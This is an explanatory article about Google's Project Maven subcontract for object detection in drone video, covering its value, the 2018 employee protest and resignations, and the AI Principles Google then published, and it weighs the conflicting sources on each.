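# Google's Project Maven contract and the 2018 employee protest against military AI work

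## What Google was hired to do for Project Maven

The United States Department of Defense began Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence, starting with software that finds objects in drone video. Google joined as a subcontractor in September 2017. When employees learned of the work early in 2018, thousands signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles, rules for its own AI work.

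Much of the dispute was over the facts of what Google was building and how it would be used. Google gave its staff and the press a short, modest description of the work. Reporters later obtained internal emails and a work timeline that add detail to that description and in places contradict it.

### Why the Pentagon started Maven

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up the programme on 26 April 2017. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he argued that the military had to adopt AI much faster to keep its lead over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He first gave the team the narrow job of providing software to help analysts process video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS).

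Work did not name a competitor in the memo. The Pentagon's main worry was a war with China, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Maven in 2026. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes Maven as a pilot project for a harder kind of war, after American forces had spent years fighting much weaker enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan. The military could start learning from ISIS footage.

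Gregory Allen (2017), an analyst of military AI, wrote that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team working around the clock could review only a fraction of it. Nobody ever looked at most of the rest. Watching the footage was dull work in which people counted cars or pedestrians on a screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force told an intelligence conference in 2017 that adding another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

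Shanahan was Maven's director, but Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it from day to day and had the idea of starting with drone video. To win Work over, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that the model put a white dot on the screen during the demonstration whenever one particular kind of object appeared. Work approved the project and wanted it in the field by the end of the year. Cukor had six people at the start, none of them an expert in AI, so he had to get that expertise from companies.

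### How object detection works

Object detection software marks where things of given classes, such as vehicles or people, appear in an image. To build it, people first go through still frames from old video, draw a box around each object of interest and label the box with a class name. Maven had as many as 38 classes, according to Conger and Cameron in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that first made Google's role public in March 2018. By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images, Allen reported, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. It needed that many because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, or through a poorer camera.

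Figure Eight, a company that farmed out small online tasks, did some of the labelling for Maven. One of its account executives told The Intercept that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military, according to an article that the blog Mesazona (2019) reposted.

Engineers then use the labelled frames to train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. An automatic procedure alters those values until the network's boxes come close to the human ones. Engineers then run the finished model on video that was not used in training. The model draws a box and attaches a class name wherever the picture resembles the labelled examples. An analyst decides whether a box labelled "truck" really contains one.

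Maven sent its early models to a base in Somalia, where the boxes they drew around objects flickered. Manson explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the models judged each frame of video separately, so a box around a parked car could vanish and return several times. The models also marked far too much. The operators disconnected the software and started using it again only after a Maven contractor came and helped them tune it.

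Even then, Manson found, the detections were wrong more than half the time. Nothing on the screen distinguished correct detections from mistakes, so an analyst had to check them all, and the model may have saved no work for someone whose job was counting cars. The error rate also excludes objects the model missed, which an analyst would catch only by watching the footage. The project's supporters stayed interested because the algorithms occasionally found something people had missed. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

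The trade publication UAS Vision reported better results at the time. It said that in a December 2017 trial in the Middle East, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time after a few days and about 80 per cent after just over a week. The two accounts may not conflict, since they concern different places and perhaps different ways of counting, but the Pentagon has released no test data that would settle the question.

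These figures describe Maven's models in general, not Google's in particular. *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google* (Simonite, 2018) describes a programme that drew on several companies. Google's schedule had military analysts starting to test its product in June 2018, half a year after the first models went into use. The early failures in Somalia are therefore weak evidence about the quality of Google's work, though good evidence about the state of the technology it had agreed to improve.

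### The contract

Google was Cukor's first choice. He first approached DeepMind and Google Brain, the company's leading AI research groups, without success. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations and was then short of customers, agreed. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor wanted Google Cloud to provide the detection algorithms and a map display showing the detected objects with their coordinates, "a kind of Google Earth for war".

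Most public information about the deal comes from The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), which quotes messages that Google staff exchanged in September 2017. Aileen Black, who led the company's sales to the US government, told colleagues that Google had come through a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". PBS News Hour named the other competitors as IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. The contract was for 18 months. Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, later gave staff the same length and an end date of March 2019, which fits a start in September 2017.

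Google was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia that held the Pentagon contract and paid Google for part of the work. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), the first report of this arrangement, noted that it hid Google's role from the public. Black wrote in her email that, under the terms with ECS, nobody could issue a press release without mutual consent, and the Defense Department "will not say anything about Google without our approval". When Gizmodo asked the Pentagon about Google in March 2018, a spokesperson declined to discuss the company, saying that Maven never names its contractors.

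Black did not expect the secret to last. She warned that reporters could obtain the contracting papers through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and asked whether it would be better to release the news "on our terms". In another message that month, she promised a call to "reinforce the need to keep Google under the radar".

Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud and a well-known computer-vision researcher, was more alarmed. She called the contract "red meat to the media" and worried about a story that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". The company had spent 2017 presenting its AI as democratic and humane, and she urged colleagues to protect that image. In the passages that The Intercept published, she worries about how the work would look but does not object to doing it.

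In October 2017 Shanahan visited Google's Advanced Solutions Lab and met 50 members of the project team, according to the internal timeline that The Intercept also obtained. On 27 October a group from Google Cloud travelled to Beale Air Force Base, a centre for drone operations, to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the product. The timeline described the core technology as detection, classification and "(limited) tracking" of certain classes of object, and said the team was considering harder uses that the customer had asked about.

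### What it was worth

Greene told a staff meeting in 2018 that the contract was "only" for $9 million. Black wrote in an email just after the deal closed that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25–30 million.

The $9 million figure Greene gave staff was 40 per cent below the $15 million the sales team had written down, and no published document explains the difference. She may have meant something like an annual figure, since $15 million over 18 months averages $10 million a year, or the amount committed up to that point, but both are guesses.

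Black also told colleagues that budgeted spending would reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. This reads more naturally as the Pentagon's expected spending on all of Maven, which several companies would share, than as a forecast of Google's own revenue. The Intercept read it as Google's revenue, and other outlets followed, but the Pentagon's later budgets fit the first reading. Maven cost about $70 million in 2017, and the Pentagon gave it another $100 million in the spring of 2018. A Department of Defense budget document then set out $221.2 million for fiscal 2020, close to Black's figure. If Google had kept its original share, it would have earned between $125 million and $150 million a year, but no one at Google is on record as predicting that.

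Some early coverage attributed the $250 million figure to Li. Engadget did so in *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018), then published a correction naming Black.

The sales team also saw Maven as a way to win much larger contracts, and for a company of Google's size the $15 million was probably the least of its attractions. Black wrote that the programme was "directly related" to a memo of 13 September about moving the Defense Department to the cloud. That memo was not among the leaked emails, but The Intercept inferred that she meant the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years that the Pentagon had announced the day before. A separate set of emails leaked to Gizmodo supports this inference. Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military* cites them as showing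 that Google officials hoped Maven would lead to a cloud contract of that size. Black also reported that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" the security certification of Google's cloud, and called this "priceless". Google needed the certification for any sensitive government work, whatever happened to Maven.

### Google's description and the documents

In March 2018 a Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was running a pilot to provide "open source TensorFlow APIs" for recognising objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's machine-learning software, and an API is a set of commands that other programs use to work with it. According to the spokesperson, the software picked out images for people to check and was meant for "non-offensive uses only".

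The mention of open-source software is accurate but leaves out most of the job. Anyone can download TensorFlow for free. The Pentagon was paying for engineers to build and refine a product on top of it, including a user interface, with advice from its future users. According to Quartz's report on the emails leaked to Gizmodo, Google had pitched the Pentagon a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let a user click on a building to see everything associated with it, and follow vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in near real time. Cukor described a very similar map display to Manson years later. Given two such separate sources, it is hard to believe that Google was only handing over a free code library, even though the company left before it delivered the display.

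The claim about unclassified data is more believable. Cukor said in the summer of 2017, in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, that labelling would run on both classified and unclassified networks. But Google had no cloud product for secret material at the time, as Conger and Cameron pointed out, so its engineers may well have handled only unclassified video. That would limit only what went into the model, because the military can run a trained detector on any feed.

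The claim that people reviewed the software's output is the best supported. Cukor had told the same audience that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". People who knew the programme told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms tagged objects and helped analysts narrow their attention to potential targets, but did not choose targets or order strikes. Even Manson, who is the most sceptical about Maven's stated purpose, describes people making the final decision to strike. Employees who feared that Google was building a weapon that fired by itself were wrong about the 2018 product.

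Most of the evidence contradicts Google's claim that its work was for "non-offensive uses only". The Intercept reported in March 2018 that the Google team was working on tools to help analysts "better target bombing strikes" against ISIS, and that, by the Pentagon's account, analysts had already used Maven for drone strikes in the Middle East. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that Cukor and his backers never meant to limit the AI to surveillance and wanted from the outset to use it to target people and objects. Cukor imagined an operator clicking on a white dot on the display Google was supposed to build, taking the dot's coordinates and aiming at them. Manson told Hendrix that officials at the time said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but she considers that she has traced the opposite intention "quite robustly".

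This finding warrants some caution. Manson based it largely on interviews given years later, when AI targeting had become a success and its founders were glad to take credit, and Kraus notes that readers may wonder whether she sometimes got a curated view. The finding is also about the Pentagon, and what Cukor planned could differ from what he told Google's negotiators. No one at Google discusses strikes in the published emails.

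Still, the distinction Google drew was weak even without Manson. Allen, an admirer of Maven, pointed out in December 2017 that the stakes are low when software counts cars, but that the same drone footage can help decide whether a particular person is a lawful target. The software draws the same box around a man on a roof whether the analyst then writes a report or calls in a missile. Google could truthfully say that its software did not fire weapons or choose whom to kill. It had much less basis for promising that the uses would be non-offensive, because its customer decided how to use the software. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

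The contract might show whether Google had secured a clause limiting the military to non-offensive uses. Without one, the spokesperson's phrase was a hope or public relations rather than a description of a legal term. The extracts from the leaked emails that reporters printed cover price, publicity and future business, but not permitted uses.

An Intercept reporter requested the official records. The Defense Department found 5,000 pages about Maven's use of Google technology and withheld all of them, The Intercept (2019) reported. It relied on a December 2018 memo, written nine months after the request, in which a senior official, Lisa Hershman, classed the pages as "critical infrastructure security information". Congress created that category largely to cover things like explosives stores and pipelines. Hershman argued that any facts about Maven, alone or pieced together, could help an enemy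 find weaknesses and endanger lives. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that none of the 5,000 pages could be released, and called the blanket exemption "the path of least resistance". The Pentagon has continued to exempt Maven from such requests for years. The exemption covers the contract, the full list of 38 object classes and the rate of false alarms.

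## The employee letter, the resignations and the replies to them

Most Google employees did not hear about Maven until late February 2018, five months after the company signed the contract. A few had known since the autumn and spent the winter objecting in private. Those objections failed, which led to the public protest.

### From private complaints to an open letter

One organiser of the campaign, who used the pseudonym Kim, told Ben Tarnoff in an interview for the magazine Jacobin that at least a dozen teams knew about Maven by January 2018. By Kim's account, objectors from Google Cloud, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere took their concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. They also went through official channels, but the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed their concerns. The objectors then explained the project in a post on the company's internal social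 network.

Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin whose team ran part of Google's cloud infrastructure, found out about Project Maven by accident in late 2017. She told Internet Health Report (2022), a Mozilla publication, that a colleague in San Francisco had warned her about a big project that would need her team. Google wanted "air gapped" data centres, which keep a customer's computers physically separate from everyone else's, so that it could handle classified information. When she asked why the company would take on something so complex and expensive, the colleague mentioned Maven. Other colleagues told her it couldn't be true.

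Early in 2018 a group of engineers in the cloud division refused to build the air gap. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported the refusal, relying on four current and former employees. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, told the engineers the company would postpone the feature. Another said only that the engineers got the feature's scope reduced. Admiring colleagues called them the "Group of Nine", and Bloomberg's sources credited them with setting off the larger protest.

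The engineers' refusal to build the air gap threatened the classified contracts that Google hoped to win next, including JEDI, but did not stop the object detection work already under way. Their power over even those future contracts was limited, because the air gap was not technically very difficult and Google could have assigned it to someone else. Bloomberg could not establish whether Google had dropped the feature.

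News of Google's work on Project Maven reached an internal mailing list in the last week of February, and Gizmodo published it on 6 March. Its reporters, Conger and Cameron, wrote that some employees were outraged that Google would help with drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised important ethical questions about machine learning.

The objectors helped write an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Nolan credits it to Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher who became a leader of the campaign. Kim says the letter drew about 100 signatures on the first night and 1,000 within a day. Google held an all-hands meeting that day. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) places the meeting in March. A woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked what voice she had in the matter. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered that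 being allowed to ask the question was her voice. Kim says almost everyone found the remark tone deaf, and that another 500 or 600 people signed that day and 1,000 more the next.

As Kim recalled, the letter gathered some 2,500 signatures within about three days, before any newspaper had printed it. The New York Times reported on the letter on 4 April, when it had more than 3,100 signatures, according to an extract that the think tank CNAS republished. By mid-May it had about 4,000, the news agency AFP reported in *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018). Kowitt gives a final figure of nearly 5,000.

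### What the letter asked for

Global News printed the short letter in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. The signers wanted Pichai to cancel Maven immediately and Google to draft, publicise and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

The second demand was far larger than the first, because cancelling Maven meant ending one 18-month subcontract, while the policy would have bound the company permanently. The signers also did not define "warfare technology". The phrase certainly covers a missile guidance system, but readers could disagree about whether it covers an object detector or cloud storage for an army. Greene's assurances were just as vague. At a staff meeting in April, she repeated that Google would not build weapons but never said what counted as one, according to Defense One's *Google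 is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018).

Greene had already told staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". The signers did not dispute this, but argued that it ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses and that the military could easily use the technology for those tasks after delivery. From this they drew their main moral claim: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

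Much of the rest of the letter is about Google's interests. The signers warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", and would put the company alongside military contractors such as Raytheon and Palantir. They quoted Google's promise never to jeopardise its users' trust. They wrote that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not excuse Google's, because Google's history, its "don't be evil" motto and its reach into billions of lives set it apart.

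### How well the replies answered it

In its April statement, Google said the technology would "flag images for human review". General Steve Wilson, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said that month that Maven was not "using machines in a targeting function". Human review addresses the concern that Google was building a drone that fired by itself, but not the signers' objection that Google could not hand its responsibility to a third party, since the analyst doing the reviewing works for that third party. Wilson's assurance conflicts with what Maven's founders later told Katrina Manson about targeting.

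The company also said that the work was "intended to save lives", and Greene called this "the overarching intent" in a June post for Google. Neither Google nor Greene specified whose lives. Nolan remembers executives talking about support for American troops, but the phrase could also mean that better identification would lead to fewer mistaken strikes on civilians. Google's best argument rests on this second reading, since more accurate identification might spare people if the strikes were going to happen anyway. The employees' letter does not address this argument.

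In ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, a group of academics had an answer to the argument that better software would reduce mistaken strikes. They pointed out that some American strikes targeted people for their patterns of behaviour, without knowing who they were. Better software would prevent some mistakes, such as taking a civilian lorry for a military one, but it can correctly detect a man on the road without establishing whether he is a fighter. The argument was also hard to reconcile with Google's promise of "non-offensive" use, because software can reduce mistaken strikes only if it affects decisions about strikes.

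Google's point about sparing analysts "highly tedious work" was true, but none of the protesters had claimed that the work was interesting.

The company's other defence was that it supplied only "open-source object recognition software available to any Google Cloud customer", according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project*. Gizmodo observed in May that the military could therefore keep using the software even if Google took no money and gave no help. But EFF, a digital rights group, noted that Google seemed to be providing expertise and staff as well, which cancelling the contract would withdraw.

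Kim often heard colleagues say, "If we don't build it, someone else will." That prediction was sound, since several large companies had competed for the contract and Maven was already using more than one supplier. The letter mentioned rivals only in discussing Google's reputation, so it did not address the objection that quitting would change nothing on the battlefield. Kim answered that a refusal at one company encourages workers elsewhere to refuse, but she had little evidence for this in 2018. Still, people can decline to take part in something they think is wrong without expecting to prevent it. Nolan gave this reason for her own decision, saying that no individual can stop a large corporation, but "I have the power to walk away and not contribute to it."

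Some defenders of the contract appealed to patriotism. Kim recalled a New York Times opinion article in May arguing that Maven served American national security, and said it had little effect inside the company, even among people who did not want the contract cancelled. Many of the campaign's supporters came from countries where the American military had done great damage. Kowitt also found that appeals to support "our" military did not always persuade a global workforce. American interests may be a good reason for an American company to take the work, but they give an engineer in Zurich much less reason to do it.

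The signers had less evidence that Maven would hurt recruitment than their wording suggests. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". The letter predicted this kind of damage, but this is one person's view, and nobody produced hiring figures.

### The meetings

Greene debated Maven on a panel with Whittaker and Vint Cerf, a Google vice president known for his early internet work at the Defense Department. The panel held the debate three times in one day so that staff in different parts of the world could watch. Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018) excerpts a New York Times report by Scott Shane, Cade Metz and Daisuke Wakabayashi, which says Greene maintained that Maven was not using AI for offensive purposes. Whittaker replied that it was hard to draw a line on how the military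 would use the technology.

Someone who attended told Gizmodo that the sessions had speakers on both sides and stressed how difficult it was to write a policy. Kim remembered them as overwhelmingly against the contract, with managers hoping some employees would defend it and none doing so. An employee of 13 years told the executives that for the first time she did not trust them. According to Kim, the executives usually replied that ethics is hard and that they could not put the business on hold while they worked it out.

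At a town hall in April, perhaps one of the same sessions, Greene said Google was drafting ethical principles and would have them in place before committing to any more work on Maven or similar projects. Defense One's sources said she regretted that Google didn't have them before it signed the contract.

The same Defense One article damaged Greene's standing in another way. She had called Maven a "proof of concept" without saying of what, and a senior defence official told the publication that it was a "pathfinder" for future collaboration between Google and the Pentagon. Kim called the article a bombshell and took it to mean that Maven was "an audition for JEDI". The official did not say this, but emails leaked later support a connection between Maven and JEDI.

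Greene's statement that the contract was worth $9 million did more lasting harm. She wrote to staff on 8 June that she "did not always have accurate information" and that the contract "actually was a different number". Her note suggests that the $9 million figure was more likely a mistake than the result of an unusual way of counting. Bloomberg also quotes her explanation that she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". Kim accused the executives of lying. Greene's note does not prove that, but it shows that she knew the figure was wrong and let it stand for fear of publicity.

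### The resignations

In mid-May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. Many of them had written down their reasons, and colleagues collected these accounts in an internal document. Several sources described the document to Gizmodo, and some of the departing employees gave interviews.

Some employees objected to any military work, or believed that people, not algorithms, should handle such sensitive and possibly lethal tasks. They also said executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections. Google had promised staff an update on its ethics policy within a few weeks, but one employee said progress seemed to have stalled. Some were unhappy about other matters, including the company's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference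 and its handling of diversity.

Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who joined Google in 2011 and left in April 2018, is one of the few departing employees who gave their names. He told Bloomberg that the company had not communicated clearly about the contract or how its customer was using the software. In the past, he said, when employees told leaders they thought a decision was bad, "it felt like you were really listened to."

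Several of the employees who resigned seem to have seen Maven as the worst example of a change they already disliked, so the resignations do not measure opposition to military AI alone. That does not make their objection to Maven insincere, but more candid management might have kept some of them from leaving.

Nolan left later and for a more specific reason, after raising Maven with nearly every senior person she could reach. The AI Principles that Google published in June finally prompted her to resign, because she thought they left room for a broad range of surveillance work. "The weapon is the tip of the spear," she told Internet Health Report, and surveillance and analysis lie behind it. She also told Kowitt that Google had been "building several steps toward killer drones". She was not on the team that built the detector, but her work would have supported later stages of Maven, so she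 knew first-hand about the data centres Google was planning.

In his introduction to the Kim interview, Tarnoff writes that dozens of employees resigned, but he gives no source. Gizmodo's figure of about a dozen is safer for May, though it doesn't include people who resigned later, such as Nolan.

### Support from outside

The academics published their letter on the day Gizmodo reported the resignations. Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and the former Google employee Lilly Irani wrote it, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, hosted it. The letter had more than 90 signatories at launch, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and nearly 300 by 15 May, according to The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018). By 25 June ICRAC listed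 1,179.

The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google founder Larry Page's graduate work at Stanford. Many others were anthropologists, lawyers or media scholars, so the total is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a group believed. One signatory listed his job as senior intelligence analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

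They asked for more than the employees had, urging Google also to refuse to let the military use the personal data it held and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Their concern about personal data was about future use, and they offered no evidence that Google had given Maven any user data. They also argued that commanders who came to trust object detection would be tempted to reduce or drop human review, and that the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. In 2018 the early detectors made too many errors to be used without an analyst, but the argument explains why human review might not continue.

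The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, tried to spread the protest to other companies. Its petition, *Tech should not be in the business of war*, called on Google to break the contract and on IBM, Microsoft and Amazon to stay out of such work. It opened on 19 April, passed 100 signatures within a day and had 332 by 1 June. That is very few for a petition open to the whole industry, and it is weak support for Kim's hope that refusal would spread.

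### How much of the staff objected

Alphabet (2018), Google's parent company, reported 85,050 employees at the end of March. The 3,100 people who had signed the letter by early April were 3.6 per cent of that total, and the 4,000 who had signed by mid-May were 4.7 per cent. A final count of 5,000 would be 5.9 per cent. The percentages for Google alone were slightly higher, because Alphabet's total includes its smaller companies. The dozen who resigned in May were about one in 7,000 Alphabet employees.

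Google later described its activist employees as a small but vocal group whose views did not represent those of the wider staff. In 2021, Michael Brown, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said that Google's military veterans and their families outnumbered the Maven protesters (Fortune, 2021). He gave no figures and assumed that veterans and their relatives supported the contract. But the woman who challenged Brin had worked for the Defense Department.

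The signatures give a minimum count of the employees who objected. At least 4,000 felt strongly enough to sign a letter to their chief executive, which is a lot for a company where staff had never resigned en masse over a business decision. The other 95 per cent may have supported Maven, not cared, or worried about their careers. Some may have wanted Maven cancelled but opposed a permanent ban on "warfare technology", and signing the letter meant endorsing both demands.

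Interviews are a poor guide to what the silent majority of employees thought. Reporters spoke mostly to people angry enough to talk, often anonymously, and Kim was an organiser speaking to a sympathetic interviewer just after a victory. Their accounts are useful for establishing what happened in meetings, especially where Kowitt's reporting matches them. Google's annual staff survey is not much help either. Confidence in Pichai and his team fell by 18 percentage points in 2018, to 74 per cent, but that year employees also learned of a censored search engine for China and a $90 million exit package for an executive accused of sexual misconduct.

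That payment set off the walkout of 1 November 2018, in which 20,000 people in 50 cities protested against Google's handling of sexual harassment. Some accounts conflate the walkout with the Maven campaign, partly because Whittaker helped to organise both. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) correctly lists them as separate events. Nobody staged a mass walkout over Maven, and when Kim spoke to Tarnoff that June, strikes were still a "riskier" tactic that the organisers might try some day.

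## How the contract ended and the AI Principles were written

Diane Greene told Google Cloud staff on 1 June 2018 that the company would keep working on Maven until its contract ran out and would not seek another. She spoke at the Weather Report, the division's weekly meeting. Google declined to comment that day, so the accounts of what she said come from unnamed people who described the meeting to reporters. The official version Greene published on 7 June leaves out the reasons she had reportedly given her staff.

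### The announcement to staff

Greene said "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Gizmodo had three sources for the meeting, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) repeats their account of her reasons. By that account, she said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. She added that Google had made its decision when it was pursuing military work more aggressively, which seems to explain why it took the contract in 2017. She did not say in either remark that the work was wrong.

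People disagreed about how much Greene had promised. That afternoon one of the protesting employees emailed the more than 4,000 people who had signed the letter. The email began "Today was big" and reported Greene as saying that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". Bergen (2018), in *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals*, pointed out that Google now had to decide which contracts counted as similar. Several people who knew of the decision told The Intercept that the company had not committed to giving up other military AI contracts. The Intercept's narrower version is safer to rely on, because the employee who sent the email had an obvious reason to exaggerate the victory. Greene did not discuss JEDI, the $10 billion cloud contract, at the meeting.

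Most reports say the contract ended in March 2019, but an Associated Press story carried in The Washington Times (2018) gave the end of 2019. March is almost certainly right, because the AP also described an 18-month deal, and a contract running from September 2017 to the end of 2019 would have lasted 27 months. The AP was summarising other outlets, and Gizmodo had written only that the contract "expires in 2019", which is easy to misread as the end of the year.

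Greene's announcement therefore came about halfway through the contract. Military analysts were due to start testing Google's product that month, so the company still had much of the practical work to do.

### The official version

In her public post on 7 June, Greene answered the calls to cancel the contract by writing that "Google Cloud honors its contracts". She confirmed that there would be no follow-on contracts for Maven and said Google was working with the Pentagon to meet its obligations in a way "that works long-term for them". She wrote that the new AI Principles meant Google would not pursue "certain types of government contracts", but she did not list the types or mention a backlash.

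Sundar Pichai published the principles on the same day. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They set seven objectives. Google's AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be safe, and be accountable to people. Google would also design privacy into it, hold its research to high scientific standards, and make the technology available for uses that fit the principles.

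Google promised only to assess its work against those objectives. It was firmer about four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, along with any technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly facilitating injury
- surveillance technologies that collect or use information in ways that break "internationally accepted norms"
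- technologies with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The ban on overall harm made an exception for risky work if Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Just below the list, the company said it was not developing AI for use in weapons but would keep working with governments and the military "in many other areas". Its examples were cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Analysing drone video was not among them, but Google did not present them as a complete list.

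### Would the principles have barred Maven?

Google was still working on Maven when it published these rules, so the project is an obvious test of them. An object detector is not itself a weapon, so the weapons clause would apply to Maven only if the project's principal purpose or implementation was to injure people or directly facilitate injury.

The clause does not apply if Maven's purpose was to help analysts get through drone video, as Robert Work's founding memo stated. The case for a ban is much stronger if Drew Cukor and his backers always meant to use Maven for targeting, as Katrina Manson concluded. Even then, the answer depends on what "principal" means. Analysts might use the software for hundreds of hours to count vehicles and once to locate a man for a missile strike. Surveillance would be the principal use if measured by hours, but the strike matters far more.

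Google may have meant "implementation" to cover how a customer uses a technology, whatever its designers intended. That reading would count against Maven if analysts used it to plan strikes, and The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked bidders for technology to help them do so. The word "directly" supports Google's case, since an analyst and a commander came between the software's output and any strike. An opponent could reply that giving someone a target's position is about as direct as help can be without firing. Google did not say which reading it preferred.

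Maven clearly used information for surveillance, so whether the surveillance clause prohibits such work depends entirely on the "internationally accepted norms". Peter Asaro, who had helped to write the academics' letter, said that the norms on espionage, mass surveillance "and even drone surveillance are all contested", according to Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*. Google could argue that it violates no norm where countries have not agreed on one, which makes the clause weakest on the most disputed practices. Google defined neither "norms" nor "principal purpose" when it published the principles.

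The other two exclusions don't settle the matter either. Greene believed Maven would save lives, the kind of benefit that could satisfy the exception for risky work. To apply the clause on international law, someone at Google would have to judge whether American drone strikes were lawful.

Google also listed factors it would weigh when judging a likely use, and these are less favourable to Maven. They include how easily a technology could be adapted to a harmful use, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or developing a custom one. Maven was custom work for a military customer that could use the result to plan strikes. But Google promised only to consider these factors, so a reviewer could acknowledge all of them and still approve the contract.

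Google's representatives did not claim that the wording of the principles ruled Maven out. A spokesperson told Wired that Google probably wouldn't take on the project again because it did not follow the spirit of the guidelines, according to Portside's *Google Sets Limits on Its Use of AI but Allows Defense Work*. The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons* describes the drone work as hypothetically permitted, since Google considered it non-offensive, but reports that a representative thought it "too close for comfort". Both answers suggest that Google would have turned Maven down in June 2018, but that the decision would have depended on its executives' judgement, and other executives could have read the same words differently.

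A Google employee told Wired that rules like the AI Principles would be hard to trust if only the company interpreted and enforced them, because business concerns could distort its decisions. Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, recommended an independent ethics board. Faisal bin Ali Jaber, who says an American drone strike in Yemen killed his brother-in-law, wrote to Sergey Brin offering to serve as an outside adviser.

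### Did the protest produce the principles?

Many accounts treat the principles as a direct result of the protest. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), for example, says that Google developed them "in response to outcry" over Maven.

The timing supports this. In April, while the letter was circulating, Greene told staff that Google would have principles in place before it committed to any more work like Maven. Fortune (2018) reported that by the end of May the company was saying its guidelines would include a ban on AI work in weaponry. Google published the principles six days after Greene announced the end of the contract. The weapons clause addresses the letter's main complaint, and Google, which made most of its money from advertising, had little other reason to bring up weapons then.

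There is also little sign that Google's leaders had changed their minds about military work. In late May, Brin was still telling employees that it was better for the world if militaries worked with Google and not only with traditional defence contractors. If he still believed that about a week before the announcement, pressure is a better explanation for the retreat than a change of mind.

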